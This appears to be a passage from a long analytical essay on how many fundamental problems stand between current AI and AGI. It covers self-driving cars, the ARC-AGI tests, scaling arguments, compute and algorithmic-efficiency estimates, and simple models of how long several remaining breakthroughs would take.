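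A careful observer might wait for progress to slow and then fit a discovery curve. The first field solves 7.3 problems in its first five years and 3.2 in the next five. A curve fitted to those figures would put the original total at about 13, with two or three problems remaining, when between nine and ten actually remain. The estimate is too low because progress slowed as the easy problems ran out, while many hard ones were still unsolved.

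Growing research effort can hide a slowdown. Computer chips improved quickly for decades, but each doubling of chip density came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, according to work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors cited in The Korea Times.

As in the example, some problems in AI do seem to have been much harder than others, since reasoning has improved a great deal and lasting learning very little. But the observer in the example cannot know in advance which problems are easy, and people who study AI have been poor judges of this. Researchers in the 2024 survey put a major mathematical result three decades away, and Bar-Hillel thought the playpen sentence was beyond any program. If sceptics call a problem hard until AI solves it and easy afterwards, "the easy ones go first" becomes true by definition, and no amount of progress could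 count against it. To avoid this, somebody has to list the hard problems beforehand. If AI solves one of them early, that should count as evidence that few problems remain.

### Self-driving cars

Driving is the best-known case in which fast early progress led people to expect success too soon. In 2004 the American defence research agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert, and the best vehicle went just over seven miles. A year later five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. In 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

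Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened a service without safety drivers to the general public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. By early 2026 it was selling several hundred thousand driverless rides a week across a handful of American metropolitan areas, so the people who said this would never happen were wrong. But the cars still worked only in areas the company had prepared for, with staff on call to give guidance when a car got stuck. Brin had predicted five years. It took eight for some residents of Phoenix, and after fourteen most of the world still had no such service.

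The difficulty lay largely in rare events. American drivers cause a death roughly once in every 80 million miles, which is about 600,000 times the length of the desert course. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its driverless cars cause deaths no more often, a company would need them to cover about 240 million miles without a death. A car that handles 99.9 per cent of situations looks nearly finished in a demonstration but is nowhere near ready to carry passengers alone. As in the unequal-difficulty example, some problems within this single task are much harder than others, and the hard ones include roadworks, emergency vehicles and odd behaviour by pedestrians. The cars of 2005 also lacked an idea that wasn't yet available, since they came before deep learning transformed computer vision.

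The 2022 writer warned against judging AGI by products like self-driving cars. A car has to decide within a fraction of a second, using a computer cheap enough to put in a car, and its mistakes can kill. An AI that takes ten seconds to answer, costs a lot to run and needs somebody to check its work could still be worth building, so there is good reason to expect useful AI research assistants long before faultless cars. This argument is weaker if AGI means an AI that can work as an unsupervised employee, because it would also have to handle rare cases. Driving may also be an unusually slow domain. In METR's comparison, the time horizon of Tesla's software grew much more slowly than horizons in mathematics or programming. Driving therefore shows that slow progress can follow a fast start, but not how often this happens.

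### The ARC-AGI tests

Early success would be better evidence if someone had identified in advance what AI lacked and built a test for exactly that. The ARC-AGI series, which the researcher François Chollet began in 2019, is the most deliberate attempt to do this. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now runs it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the series' aim as measuring the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

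| Test | Introduced | Task | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids | About 20 per cent, 2020 contest | 53.5 per cent, 2024 contest |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | The same, with several rules interacting | 24 per cent, 2025 contest | 91.25 per cent, 2026 contest |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Explore an unfamiliar game without instructions | 0.26 per cent, March 2026 | 70.3 or 100 per cent, November 2026 |

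The history of ARC-AGI-1 is evidence that such a test can detect an important advance. Language models grew enormously between 2019 and 2024 and still did badly on its coloured-grid puzzles. Then OpenAI's o1 and o3 began to solve them by reasoning at length before answering. Models with only pretraining still did poorly in 2026. The same reasoning methods later made coding agents practical, so the rise in scores reflected an advance that was useful well beyond the test.

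New ideas were still needed after o3's result, as ARC Prize's founders said in January 2025 (ARC Prize, 2025). Some of the later improvement may have come from practice on similar puzzles. When the foundation gave Google's Gemini 3 a puzzle written only in numbers, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning. ARC puzzles use those colours, but the prompt hadn't mentioned them. Developers can also have a model write similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. A model trained this way might solve the puzzles with very little of the ability they were meant to measure.

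Small specialised systems can also make progress on a benchmark without being generally intelligent. Paktechstan's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. The model is less than a two-thousandth of the size of GPT-3 and nobody would call it a general intelligence, yet it beat the previous year's winning score, which was set on different puzzles.

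The foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to be harder to practise for. Each game uses a 64 by 64 grid and allows at most seven kinds of action. The designers rejected pairs of games as too alike if one program could solve both and was at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people, so blind trial and error earns little. People can solve every game, most in a few minutes.

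When the foundation released the test, even the best models scored below 1 per cent. Chollet said at the time that rapid improvement in scores would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Scores then rose very quickly. By September GPT-6 Astra had nearly completed the games on a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on that set-up and 70.3 per cent on the foundation's standard one.

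### Was it the model or the software around it?

The two set-ups in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* differ in what the model can keep between moves. The standard version lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to write. The adapted version preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next and condenses it when the conversation gets long.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the near-perfect figure to the surrounding software, which developers call a harness. The software clearly matters a great deal, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the adapted version contains no knowledge of the games and only lets the model reuse its own work. On the standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 38.6 per cent at medium reasoning effort to 62.7 at maximum, while on the adapted one it stayed between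 98.4 and 99.9 over the same range. Extra effort made almost no difference when the model could keep its reasoning, so on the standard set-up it probably spent much of its effort working out again what it had already understood. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had an even wider gap, scoring 49.8 per cent on the standard set-up and 97.5 on an adapted one.

The standard set-up is better for comparing companies because it treats them all alike, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on it with 81.2 per cent. The adapted score is more relevant to whether a fundamental problem remains. A person playing the game keeps their train of thought between moves, and if known software can give a model that ability, the lack of it wasn't a fundamental problem.

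### What the fall of ARC-AGI-3 is worth

The result is strong evidence that AI can now explore an unfamiliar setting, work out its rules and plan within it, at least in small, tidy worlds. GPT-6 Astra turned the games into compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them. That is close to what people meant by "world models" when they said AI lacked them.

How far the result should move someone towards "few" again depends on the likelihoods. Suppose such a test had a 0.7 chance of being solved within a year if few problems remain. Someone who believed that it isolated the central missing ability might have put the chance at 0.1 if many remain, and should go from 50 to 88 per cent confidence that few do. Someone who had seen two earlier ARC tests solved while many problems remained might have put it at 0.5, and should go from 50 to only 58 per cent.

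There are reasons to prefer a figure nearer 0.5. Games suit reinforcement learning well because developers can build many of them and run each one thousands of times. The foundation kept its test games private and unlike the public ones, but it couldn't stop companies from training on their own games with hidden rules. If they did, a high score might reflect skill at a broad family of puzzles more than an ability to adapt to anything. Simon Frieder, who worked on the 2026 contest's winning ARC-AGI-2 entry, drew a similar distinction in the press release *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). He said the decisive question is how efficiently an AI acquires the skills for new tasks, not how many tasks it can solve after training.

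The test is also narrow by design. The games wait for the player to move, so the player doesn't need quick reactions. The designers kept perception simple, left out language and aimed for sessions of about 20 minutes. An agent also doesn't have to remember one game when it starts the next. It could therefore play every game perfectly and still be unable to improve at a job over six months.

The foundation is already working on ARC-AGI-4, which it plans to launch in early 2027. According to Paktechstan, the new test will target an "invention gap", meaning tasks that call for new ideas rather than applications of known ones. An optimist could fairly complain that the target moves whenever AI reaches it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) had presented ARC-AGI-3 as a way to identify what AGI still requires, and a successor was under way within nine months of that test's launch. But another test is weak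 evidence for either side, because as long as AI lacks any ability needed for AGI, whether one or fifty, there will be a test it fails.

A more informative measure would be how hard it is for designers to invent tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. If few abilities are missing, this should become increasingly difficult. In late 2026 it still wasn't very difficult. GPT-6 Astra had nearly completed ARC-AGI-3, but it fell far behind people on *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, which consists of questions about ordinary photographs and video clips.

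## Can scaling alone solve what remains?

Some abilities that AI lacked in 2020 required only a bigger model. GPT-3's smaller versions mostly failed at three-digit subtraction, while the full-sized one mostly succeeded. People who think scaling is enough expect lasting learning, reliable vision and long-term planning to come in much the same way.

### Gwern's argument

Soon after GPT-3 appeared, Gwern argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that the missing parts of intelligence should follow as neural networks are scaled up. Networks improve predictably as they grow, and simple networks that were merely large have developed abilities that researchers had tried to build with special mechanisms. Nobody has found the size at which this stops. Intelligence may therefore be no more than simple units and learning rules applied to varied experience on an enormous scale.

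The evidence for the first premise was good. Gwern had expected the curve to start bending by about 100 billion parameters, but GPT-3 was larger than that and still followed the curve. For the second premise, the essay gives examples from many fields. Agents trained on hundreds of levels of a video game learned those levels and got worse at others, while agents trained on thousands began to cope with levels they had never seen.

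Gwern also suggested why size might produce real understanding. A network can lower its loss by memorising answers or by finding the rule behind them. Memorising works well at first. But there are 810,000 ways to add two three-digit numbers and 8.1 billion ways to add two five-digit numbers, so a table of answers becomes 10,000 times longer while the rule for carrying stays the same length. With enough varied text, the rule takes up less of the network's capacity than memorised answers would, and a network large enough to hold the rule will tend to learn it.

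Money wasn't yet a limit on scaling. GPT-3 had cost perhaps 5 million dollars to train, and Gwern thought a model 100 times bigger would cost at most a hundredth of what the Manhattan Project did.

The conclusion is less secure than the premises because the loss is predictable but is a poor guide to particular abilities. Research cited by Sarma and colleagues suggests that some abilities improve more smoothly than they seem to. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right half the time, it gets the whole answer right about 3 per cent of the time. At 80 per cent per digit, it gets 33 per cent of answers right, and at 95 per cent, it gets 77 per cent. The steady improvement looks like a sudden leap because an answer with four correct digits gets no credit. But this supports the case for scaling only for abilities that are already improving. A model whose parameters stay fixed after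 release can't store new experience in them, however large it is.

In the essay, Gwern calls GPT-3's design obsolete and flawed, and doesn't claim that it is enough. Gwern expects models like GPT-3 to supply understanding to other systems, such as robots. When asked whether GPT was part of AGI, Gwern answered, "Not the whole picture, but a big part."

### What would it cost?

Later in 2020, Finnveden, in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, tried to work out how far scaling would have to go. He took the scores of the eight models in the GPT-3 paper on 11 categories of task, such as translation and reading comprehension. To compare the categories he put them on one scale:

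$$\text{progress} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{score from guessing}}{\text{best possible score} - \text{score from guessing}}$$

On a four-choice test where the best possible score is 95 per cent, a model that scores 60 per cent has made half the possible progress beyond the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Finnveden plotted this measure of progress against each model's loss, extended the trends with straight lines and S-shaped curves, and used the scaling laws to calculate how much computation each level of loss would take.

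Training takes about 6*ND* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens, so GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23. Under the scaling law Finnveden used, the best amount of text grows as *N*^0.74, so computation grows as *N*^1.74. A model 100 times as large needs about 30 times as much text and 3,000 times as much computation.

He concluded that near-perfect scores would take at least a thousand times as much computation as GPT-3, which would have cost about $1 billion. He thought models would more likely than not reach those scores with 100,000 to a million times as much computation as GPT-3, at a cost of $100 billion to $1 trillion in 2020 prices. Better software and cheaper chips might reduce that cost to between $1 billion and $10 billion within a decade.

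Finnveden thought a model with such scores could easily take over much customer service, routine office work and research assistance. But he thought it would probably still be much worse than people at many important tasks, and wouldn't automate most of the economy. The benchmarks didn't test long-term planning or coming up with new scientific ideas, so even a perfect extrapolation of their scores wouldn't show when scaling would supply those abilities.

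### The bet on checkable tasks

The argument has since changed. Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes the laboratories' current bet, which is to use reinforcement learning to train models on millions of computer-checkable tasks in thousands of different settings. They hope this will produce general problem-solving skill, including the ability to keep making progress for weeks on a vague assignment despite mistakes.

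People who believe in the bet argue that poor sample efficiency in training matters less because a company trains a model once and then uses it in billions of sessions. Patel estimates that models are about a millionth as efficient as humans during training. If a skill takes a million times as much experience as a person would need, and a billion sessions share the result, each session's share is a thousandth of one person's experience. The model's speed of learning within a session is then what matters, and that has been improving.

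They have a similar answer to the problem of fixed parameters. New employees often take six months to become useful. If a model could keep six months of work in its context, it might never need to change its parameters.

A full-time reader would get through roughly 15 million words in that time, or 21 million tokens, which is about 20 times what a million-token context can hold. A standard transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a context 20 times as long needs about 400 times as many comparisons. Researchers have designs that avoid much of this computation. Employees don't read all day, but what they see and hear would take up far more space than text.

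Making contexts long enough looks like an engineering problem, but Patel doubts that models would use them well. Amodei told him that a model may do worse if it trains on short contexts and then has to work with long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that practice on short tasks doesn't fully carry over to long ones, in which case practice on office tasks may not carry over to building a company. He admits he may be reading too much into the remark, and he probably is, since Amodei was talking about the length of the text, not the kind of task. Patel's stronger objection is that people compress their work experience instead of keeping a complete record of it, and this helps them generalise. A model that only adds to its context doesn't get that benefit, and it loses everything it learned there when the context is cleared.

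Patel calls it "an open empirical question" whether training on checkable tasks generalises this widely. Companies have spent billions of dollars on this training, and nobody knows what spending a trillion would produce.

### Is the age of scaling over?

Sutskever, whose 2012 work on image recognition did much to start the deep-learning boom, thinks the easy gains are gone. He calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and says the field is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers" (Transformer, *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*).

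GPT-4.5 seemed to prove him right. OpenAI released it in February 2025 after an unusually large pretraining run, and many people found it disappointing. GPT-5 then used less pretraining computation than GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives the scaling side's explanation that both setbacks were temporary. OpenAI didn't have enough chips for the next big run, and reasoning training had turned out to be a cheaper way to improve models.

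Figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 support this reply. They show the loss of 13 models after pretraining, measured on code kept out of the training data. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the same data as confirmation that pretraining hasn't stalled.

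The bend in the curve may be partly an artefact of the test set, which is small and comes from OpenAI's own codebase. A model that had simply trained on more code of that kind would do better on it. Even so, it is hard to argue that further gains from pretraining were impossible by 2025.

This doesn't refute Sutskever, though. A footnote to the announcement, described in the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power. If research was half the reason, pretraining recovered partly because people had new ideas about how to do it. But Sutskever's dates look doubtful, because OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, as Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. During much of the supposed age of scaling,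 OpenAI's progress came from other kinds of training.

### Text, chips and electricity

Scaling also requires more text. Researchers found in 2022 that the amount of training text should grow about as fast as the model, so 100 times the computation calls for ten times the text. That is faster growth than Finnveden had assumed. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will use up the stock of good public text sometime between 2026 and 2032.

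Developers can add video, private documents and text written by models to their training data. Training on checkable tasks also avoids the shortage, because the model produces its own attempts, but it learns little from each one. A pass or a fail carries at most one bit of information, and the average is only 0.08 bits if the model succeeds once in 100 tries. An attempt may run to 10,000 tokens, whereas pretraining on a text of that length would correct the model at every token. This source of data is nearly inexhaustible, but using it takes a lot of computation.

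Electricity limits scaling too. An analyst at Epoch AI told Transformer that a training run of 10^27 operations would need at least 200,000 of the chips that were standard in 2025. If each chip, with its cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, 200,000 chips would draw 280 megawatts. A run of 10^29 operations, in the middle of the range where Finnveden expected near-perfect scores, would need 20 million such chips and 28 gigawatts, roughly the average electricity demand of Great Britain.

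Chip production may limit scaling sooner. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that the largest training runs grow about fourfold a year. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At those rates, a run using 5 per cent of the world's capacity would need all of it in a little over six years. The biggest laboratories have increased their computing power faster than the world total by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI expects this to become harder within a few years, as their share gets large (*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*).

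The usual reply is that developers won't need so much. Each year, chips give about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of three or more. Together, these reduce the cost of that result about 1,800-fold in five years. This is a good answer to the claim that progress will stop, but anyone who gives it has to give up the claim that scale is enough, since most of the saving comes from better algorithms.

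### Are language models the wrong kind of system?

Yann LeCun thinks scaling would not be enough even if chips and electricity were free. Before leaving Meta in 2025, he said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." He thinks LLMs lack any grounding in the senses, as well as the world models and planning he has long called for. His company, AMI Labs, is working on systems like V-JEPA that can also predict the results of actions. He helped develop an early one, V-JEPA 2, at Meta, and a robot using it could, on command, move objects it had never seen before.

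A defender of scaling can point out that language models have since learned to plan a day's work and figure out the rules of unfamiliar games. LeCun could answer that games on a small grid aren't the physical world, where models still make elementary mistakes. V-JEPA 2 shows that his approach can work on short tasks, but it doesn't show that language models can't eventually learn the same things. Transformer's reporter found little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working, and thought the sceptics were relying mostly on a hunch.

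The meaning of LeCun's sentence also depends heavily on the word "just". Companies now train models on images as well as text, give them tools and put them through a great deal of reinforcement learning. His sentence doesn't rule out reaching AGI with that combination, and hardly anyone still proposes to get there by enlarging a pure text predictor.

Genewein and colleagues report a "relatively broad consensus" that pretraining, fine-tuning and fixed parameters, even with reasoning and tools added, won't reach human level. They report this even though their employer has good reason to hope these methods will succeed. But specialists have recently forecast poorly, mostly by expecting too little progress, so their agreement is only moderate evidence.

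### What produced the progress so far?

If scale almost entirely determined what models can do, models with similar pretraining should have similar abilities. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives figures from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, that can be used to test this. The capability score in these figures is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

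| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 had by far the lowest loss and scored ten points higher than GPT-4o. o3 had almost the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 22 points higher, because OpenAI had trained it to reason. If further drops in loss had raised the score at the same rate as GPT-4.5's, pretraining would have had to bring the loss down to about 0.84 to match o3. OpenAI's models didn't reach that loss until 2026. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 with practically no difference in loss.

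Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of its four measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models.

Part of o3's ability still comes from pretraining. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that other techniques mostly harness the intelligence that pretraining creates. GPT-4, with a loss of about 0.91, was the first OpenAI model that could use written-out reasoning productively, and OpenAI's reasoning models developed from that ability. When the company moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76, it began to get breakthroughs in mathematics. This fits the scaling hypothesis well, but models improved in many ways at once, so the timing alone can't show that the lower loss was responsible.

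### How much computation did it take?

Kaplan was one of the physicists who measured the scaling laws in 2020. In December 2026, he wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were the best in the world at something.

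Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days, which comes to roughly 2 × 10^25 operations if the chips ran at a third of their top speed. Most Claude models of 2026 therefore used less than five times as much computation as GPT-4, a model from March 2023. If computation had grown fourfold a year, it would have increased 64-fold in those three years.

The figure also lets us test Finnveden's forecast. It is about 320 times GPT-3's computation, less than a third of the minimum he gave for near-perfect benchmark scores, yet these models can do much more than the office tasks he had in mind. He had allowed for better software to reduce the computation needed by a factor of ten or so, but it evidently reduced it by more.

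"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, thinks Anthropic's very largest models probably used more. Training is also only part of the computation behind a model, because researchers run large numbers of experiments to find out which ideas work. Kaplan himself calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes that spending on computation also speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. A company with good researchers but few chips might not have found the same improvements.

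METR reached a compatible conclusion from internal data. Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the year to October 2026 as in the two years before. Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR "confidently" ruled out growth in training computation as the cause. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion in detail.

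### Dividing the credit

To divide the credit more generally, researchers measure efficiency, meaning how much less computation it takes each year to reach the same level of ability. If computation grows by a factor of *c* a year and efficiency by a factor of *a*, the combined effect is as if computation had grown by *ac*. The share due to efficiency is then

$$\text{share} = \frac{\log a}{\log a + \log c}$$

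Older studies, which mostly covered models up to 2023, found that efficiency tripled each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) used a longer list of tests. Benchmarks go out of date so fast that old and new models have seldom been tested on the same ones, so Ho and colleagues fitted a single scale for model ability and benchmark difficulty. This lets them compare a model tested only on easy benchmarks with one tested only on hard benchmarks, using other models tested on both. Genewein and colleagues report the resulting estimate as about a sixfold efficiency gain each year.

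MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that algorithms improve 16-fold to 60-fold a year, based on the model that reached each capability level with the least computation between 2023 and 2025. The table assumes that computation quadruples every year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Share of progress due to efficiency |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 44 per cent |
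| 6-fold | 56 per cent |
| 16-fold | 67 per cent |
| 60-fold | 75 per cent |

The highest figures are probably too high as a measure of progress from new ideas. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the MIRI post objected that these figures depend on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers used a huge amount of computation to make up for inefficient methods. Suppose the first model to reach some level of performance used five times as much computation as the best methods of the time required, and a year later an efficient rival reached the same level with a third of the required amount. The measured gain would be 15-fold, although the best methods had improved only threefold.

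Even the lowest estimate attributes nearly half of the progress to better methods. That contradicts the view of those Sarma and colleagues call scaling maximalists, who regard algorithmic improvements as incidental compared with adding computation.

### A few large ideas or many small ones?

If most of the efficiency gains came from rare inventions, progress might stall until the next one. If they came mostly from thousands of small improvements, developers can probably continue as they are.

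Genewein and colleagues favour the second account. They say the gains come largely from many incremental changes and less from breakthroughs like the transformer. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which draws mainly on a 2025 paper by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attributes far more of the gains to the transformer. Replacing the older LSTM design with it in 2017 and 2018 brought a huge gain, which grows as models get larger. The other large gain came from the 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training text.

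Both accounts can fit the same record, because one idea can look like steady progress. Take two designs with invented scaling laws, where *C*₀ is the amount of computation at which they do equally well:

$$L_{\text{old}} = \left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)^{-0.04}, \qquad L_{\text{new}} = \left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)^{-0.06}$$

The old design needs (*C*/*C*₀)^0.5 times as much computation to match the new design at computation *C*. The new design is therefore ten times as efficient at 100 times *C*₀, and 100 times as efficient at 10,000 times *C*₀. If computation quadruples every year, the measured efficiency gain doubles every year, even without further new ideas.

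*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives another invented example. A design that activates only part of the network for each token might save 10 per cent in a small model but make a large one four times as efficient.

In such cases it makes little sense to credit the idea or the computation alone, since each would have helped much less without the other. More computation also lets a chess program look further ahead, but how much further depends on its search method. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so a program that examines every line needs about 35 times the computation to look one move further. A thousand times the computation lets it look about two moves further. Alpha-beta pruning, a method for skipping lines that can't affect the choice, can reduce the 35 to about six, and the same thousandfold increase then adds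 nearly four moves.

Gundlach's account is harder to apply to the years since 2023. GPT-3 already used the transformer, and a 2026 model that uses less than five times GPT-4's computation can't get most of its advantage from a design that improves only with scale. Training on reasoning was one large change in that period. Better data and many smaller improvements probably account for much of the rest, but companies publish too little for outsiders to work out the proportions.

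### Does this mean that new breakthroughs are needed?

The record is strong evidence against the idea that developers could have kept scaling up GPT-3 without changing its recipe. It's weaker evidence about whether any fundamental problem remains, because of how algorithmic progress is measured. Epoch AI explains in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the term means a reduction in the computation required for the same capability, whether through better algorithms or better data. These figures therefore treat every idea as a way to achieve with less computation something that more computation could also have achieved. They can't measure an idea that supplied an ability no amount of computation would supply, because the reduction would be infinite.

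The improvements of the past few years also came mostly from familiar kinds of work, such as filtering text, adjusting the size of models and generating practice problems. Someone who says that present methods are enough, and counts such work as ordinary engineering, can accept everything Kaplan wrote. The record refutes a narrower view than the one most optimists now hold.

It doesn't give optimists much support either. If lasting learning has barely advanced during six years of steady improvement, more improvement of the same kind is unlikely to be enough.

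Genewein and colleagues distinguish "evolutions" of the present approach from paradigm shifts, such as a completely new architecture or way of training. They count very long contexts, working memory and continual learning as evolutions because many researchers are already working on them with the biggest models. They think some of these evolutions will be necessary for AGI, and that paradigm shifts are likely only if the evolutions stop producing gains. But a problem can remain unsolved even when many researchers are working on it. If continual learning requires another real discovery, that discovery should count as a breakthrough, even if the resulting system still looks like a transformer.

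### What would settle it?

Sarma and colleagues expect the best evidence to come from training runs that cost 10 billion dollars or more. At Finnveden's 2020 price for computation, and assuming chips improve 1.5-fold a year, a run of that size would use somewhere around 10^28 operations, at least 100 times what most Claude models of 2026 used. Both sides expect the loss to fall, so a lower loss wouldn't settle their disagreement. They would look at whether the model did better on unfamiliar problems, questions of cause and effect, and long jobs with many steps.

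A single very expensive model couldn't show whether scaling alone is enough. Companies change their methods from one model to the next, so if it succeeded, outsiders wouldn't know whether size was the reason. A cleaner experiment would use the same method to train models of several sizes, as Brown and colleagues did with GPT-3, and then test them on the abilities that have lagged behind.

The rate of improvement would matter as much as its direction. Suppose a model's score on judging depth in photographs rose from 20 to 24 to 28 per cent with two tenfold increases in computation. Scaling would be helping, but at that rate reaching 90 per cent would take more than 15 further tenfold increases, and there will never be enough electricity for that. If the score rose from 20 to 45 to 70 per cent instead, one more tenfold increase might be enough to reach 90.

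Testing the bet on checkable tasks requires a different experiment. A laboratory could train one model on ten kinds of work, a second on 100 and a third on 1,000, with the same total computation, and test all three on kinds of work excluded from the training, such as negotiating a contract. If scores on the excluded work rose nearly as fast as scores on the practised work, that would answer Patel's main doubt. If scores on the excluded work levelled off while scores on the practised work kept rising, developers would need separate practice for every occupation, and many occupations offer no way to get it.

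One could test lasting learning by giving the same job for six months to a new employee and to a model with fixed parameters and a very long context, then comparing how often each makes a mistake in the first week and in the last. If the model improved as much as the person, its inability to update its parameters would not be a fundamental problem. If it improved for two weeks and then stopped, and a model ten times the size stopped at about the same point, that would be good evidence that more scaling wouldn't solve the problem.

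## If only a few problems remain, is the remaining work small?

If an experiment like that showed that scaling won't give models lasting learning, and that lasting learning is one of only two ideas still missing, Hassabis's count of one or two breakthroughs would be right. AGI could still be decades away if either idea is very hard to find, or if work on the second has to wait for the first.

### Two problems or twelve

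Take *n* problems that each need *τ* years of work on average, and assume that an unsolved problem has the same chance of a solution every year. (The times then follow what statisticians call an exponential distribution.) If researchers work on one problem at a time, they need *nτ* years on average. If they work on all of them at once, the first solution takes only *τ*/*n* years, because it could come from any of the *n* problems. The next takes *τ*/(*n* − 1), and so on, until the last problem takes *τ* years by itself. The average totals are

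$$\text{one after another: } n\tau \qquad\quad \text{all at once: } \tau\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \cdots + \tfrac{1}{n}\right)$$

The table gives the results when each problem takes five years on average.

| Problems | Years, one after another | Years, all at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 20 | 10.4 |
| 12 | 60 | 15.5 |

If researchers can work on all the problems at once, twelve take only about twice as long as two, and a thirteenth would add less than five months. Whether the problems depend on each other can matter more than how many there are. Four problems that researchers have to solve in order take 20 years, longer than twelve they can work on at the same time.

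A single hard problem can matter even more. If one of two problems takes five years on average and the other takes 50, solving both takes about 50.5 years on average, even if researchers work on them at the same time. That is over three times as long as solving twelve five-year problems at the same time.

The same arithmetic applies to Hassabis's forecast. In October he expected AGI within two to three years. For researchers to have an even chance of finding everything that is missing within three years, a single missing breakthrough would have to take 4.3 years on average. If two are missing, each would have to take about 2.4 years on average if researchers look for both at once, or about 1.8 if they can't start on the second until they have the first. These figures leave no time for building a finished system from the ideas. So his forecast depends on the missing ideas being few and fairly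 easy to find.

### Six months per obstacle

In early 2023, staff at Conjecture, an AI-safety company, wrote on LessWrong that they could think of no obstacle to AGI that would last more than six months once people made a serious effort to remove it. They also saw a significant probability of AGI within five years. They thought nobody knew how to make AI safe and wanted companies to stop racing to build it, so they weren't making these claims to sell AI.

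They invited readers who believed in major obstacles to say so in the comments but asked them not to name the obstacles, presumably because a public list might help the companies. Without names, nobody could later check which obstacles had been overcome. The claim also applied only after serious effort had begun, so if an obstacle survived, the claim's defenders could say that nobody had seriously tried.

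One commenter offered to bet that asking ten authors from the leading machine-learning conferences would turn up more than ten well-defined obstacles. Another replied that specialists are poor judges of how fast the whole field is moving, citing Google, whose engineers were surprised by ChatGPT even though they had been working on similar systems.

The bet is less damaging to Conjecture's claim than it sounds. If ten obstacles each took six months to solve, companies working on all of them at once would finish in six months. Solving them one after another would take five years, the period in which Conjecture's staff thought AGI might well arrive. To refute the claim, a critic needs to identify at least one obstacle that would take much longer to solve.

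Some commenters gave hints. One, who had worked in AI on and off since 1979, knew of at least one obstacle but did not name it at first. The commenter later said it was agency, because language models contained a great deal of knowledge but were poor at pursuing goals. Another pointed to reliability, which robots need because their mistakes break things.

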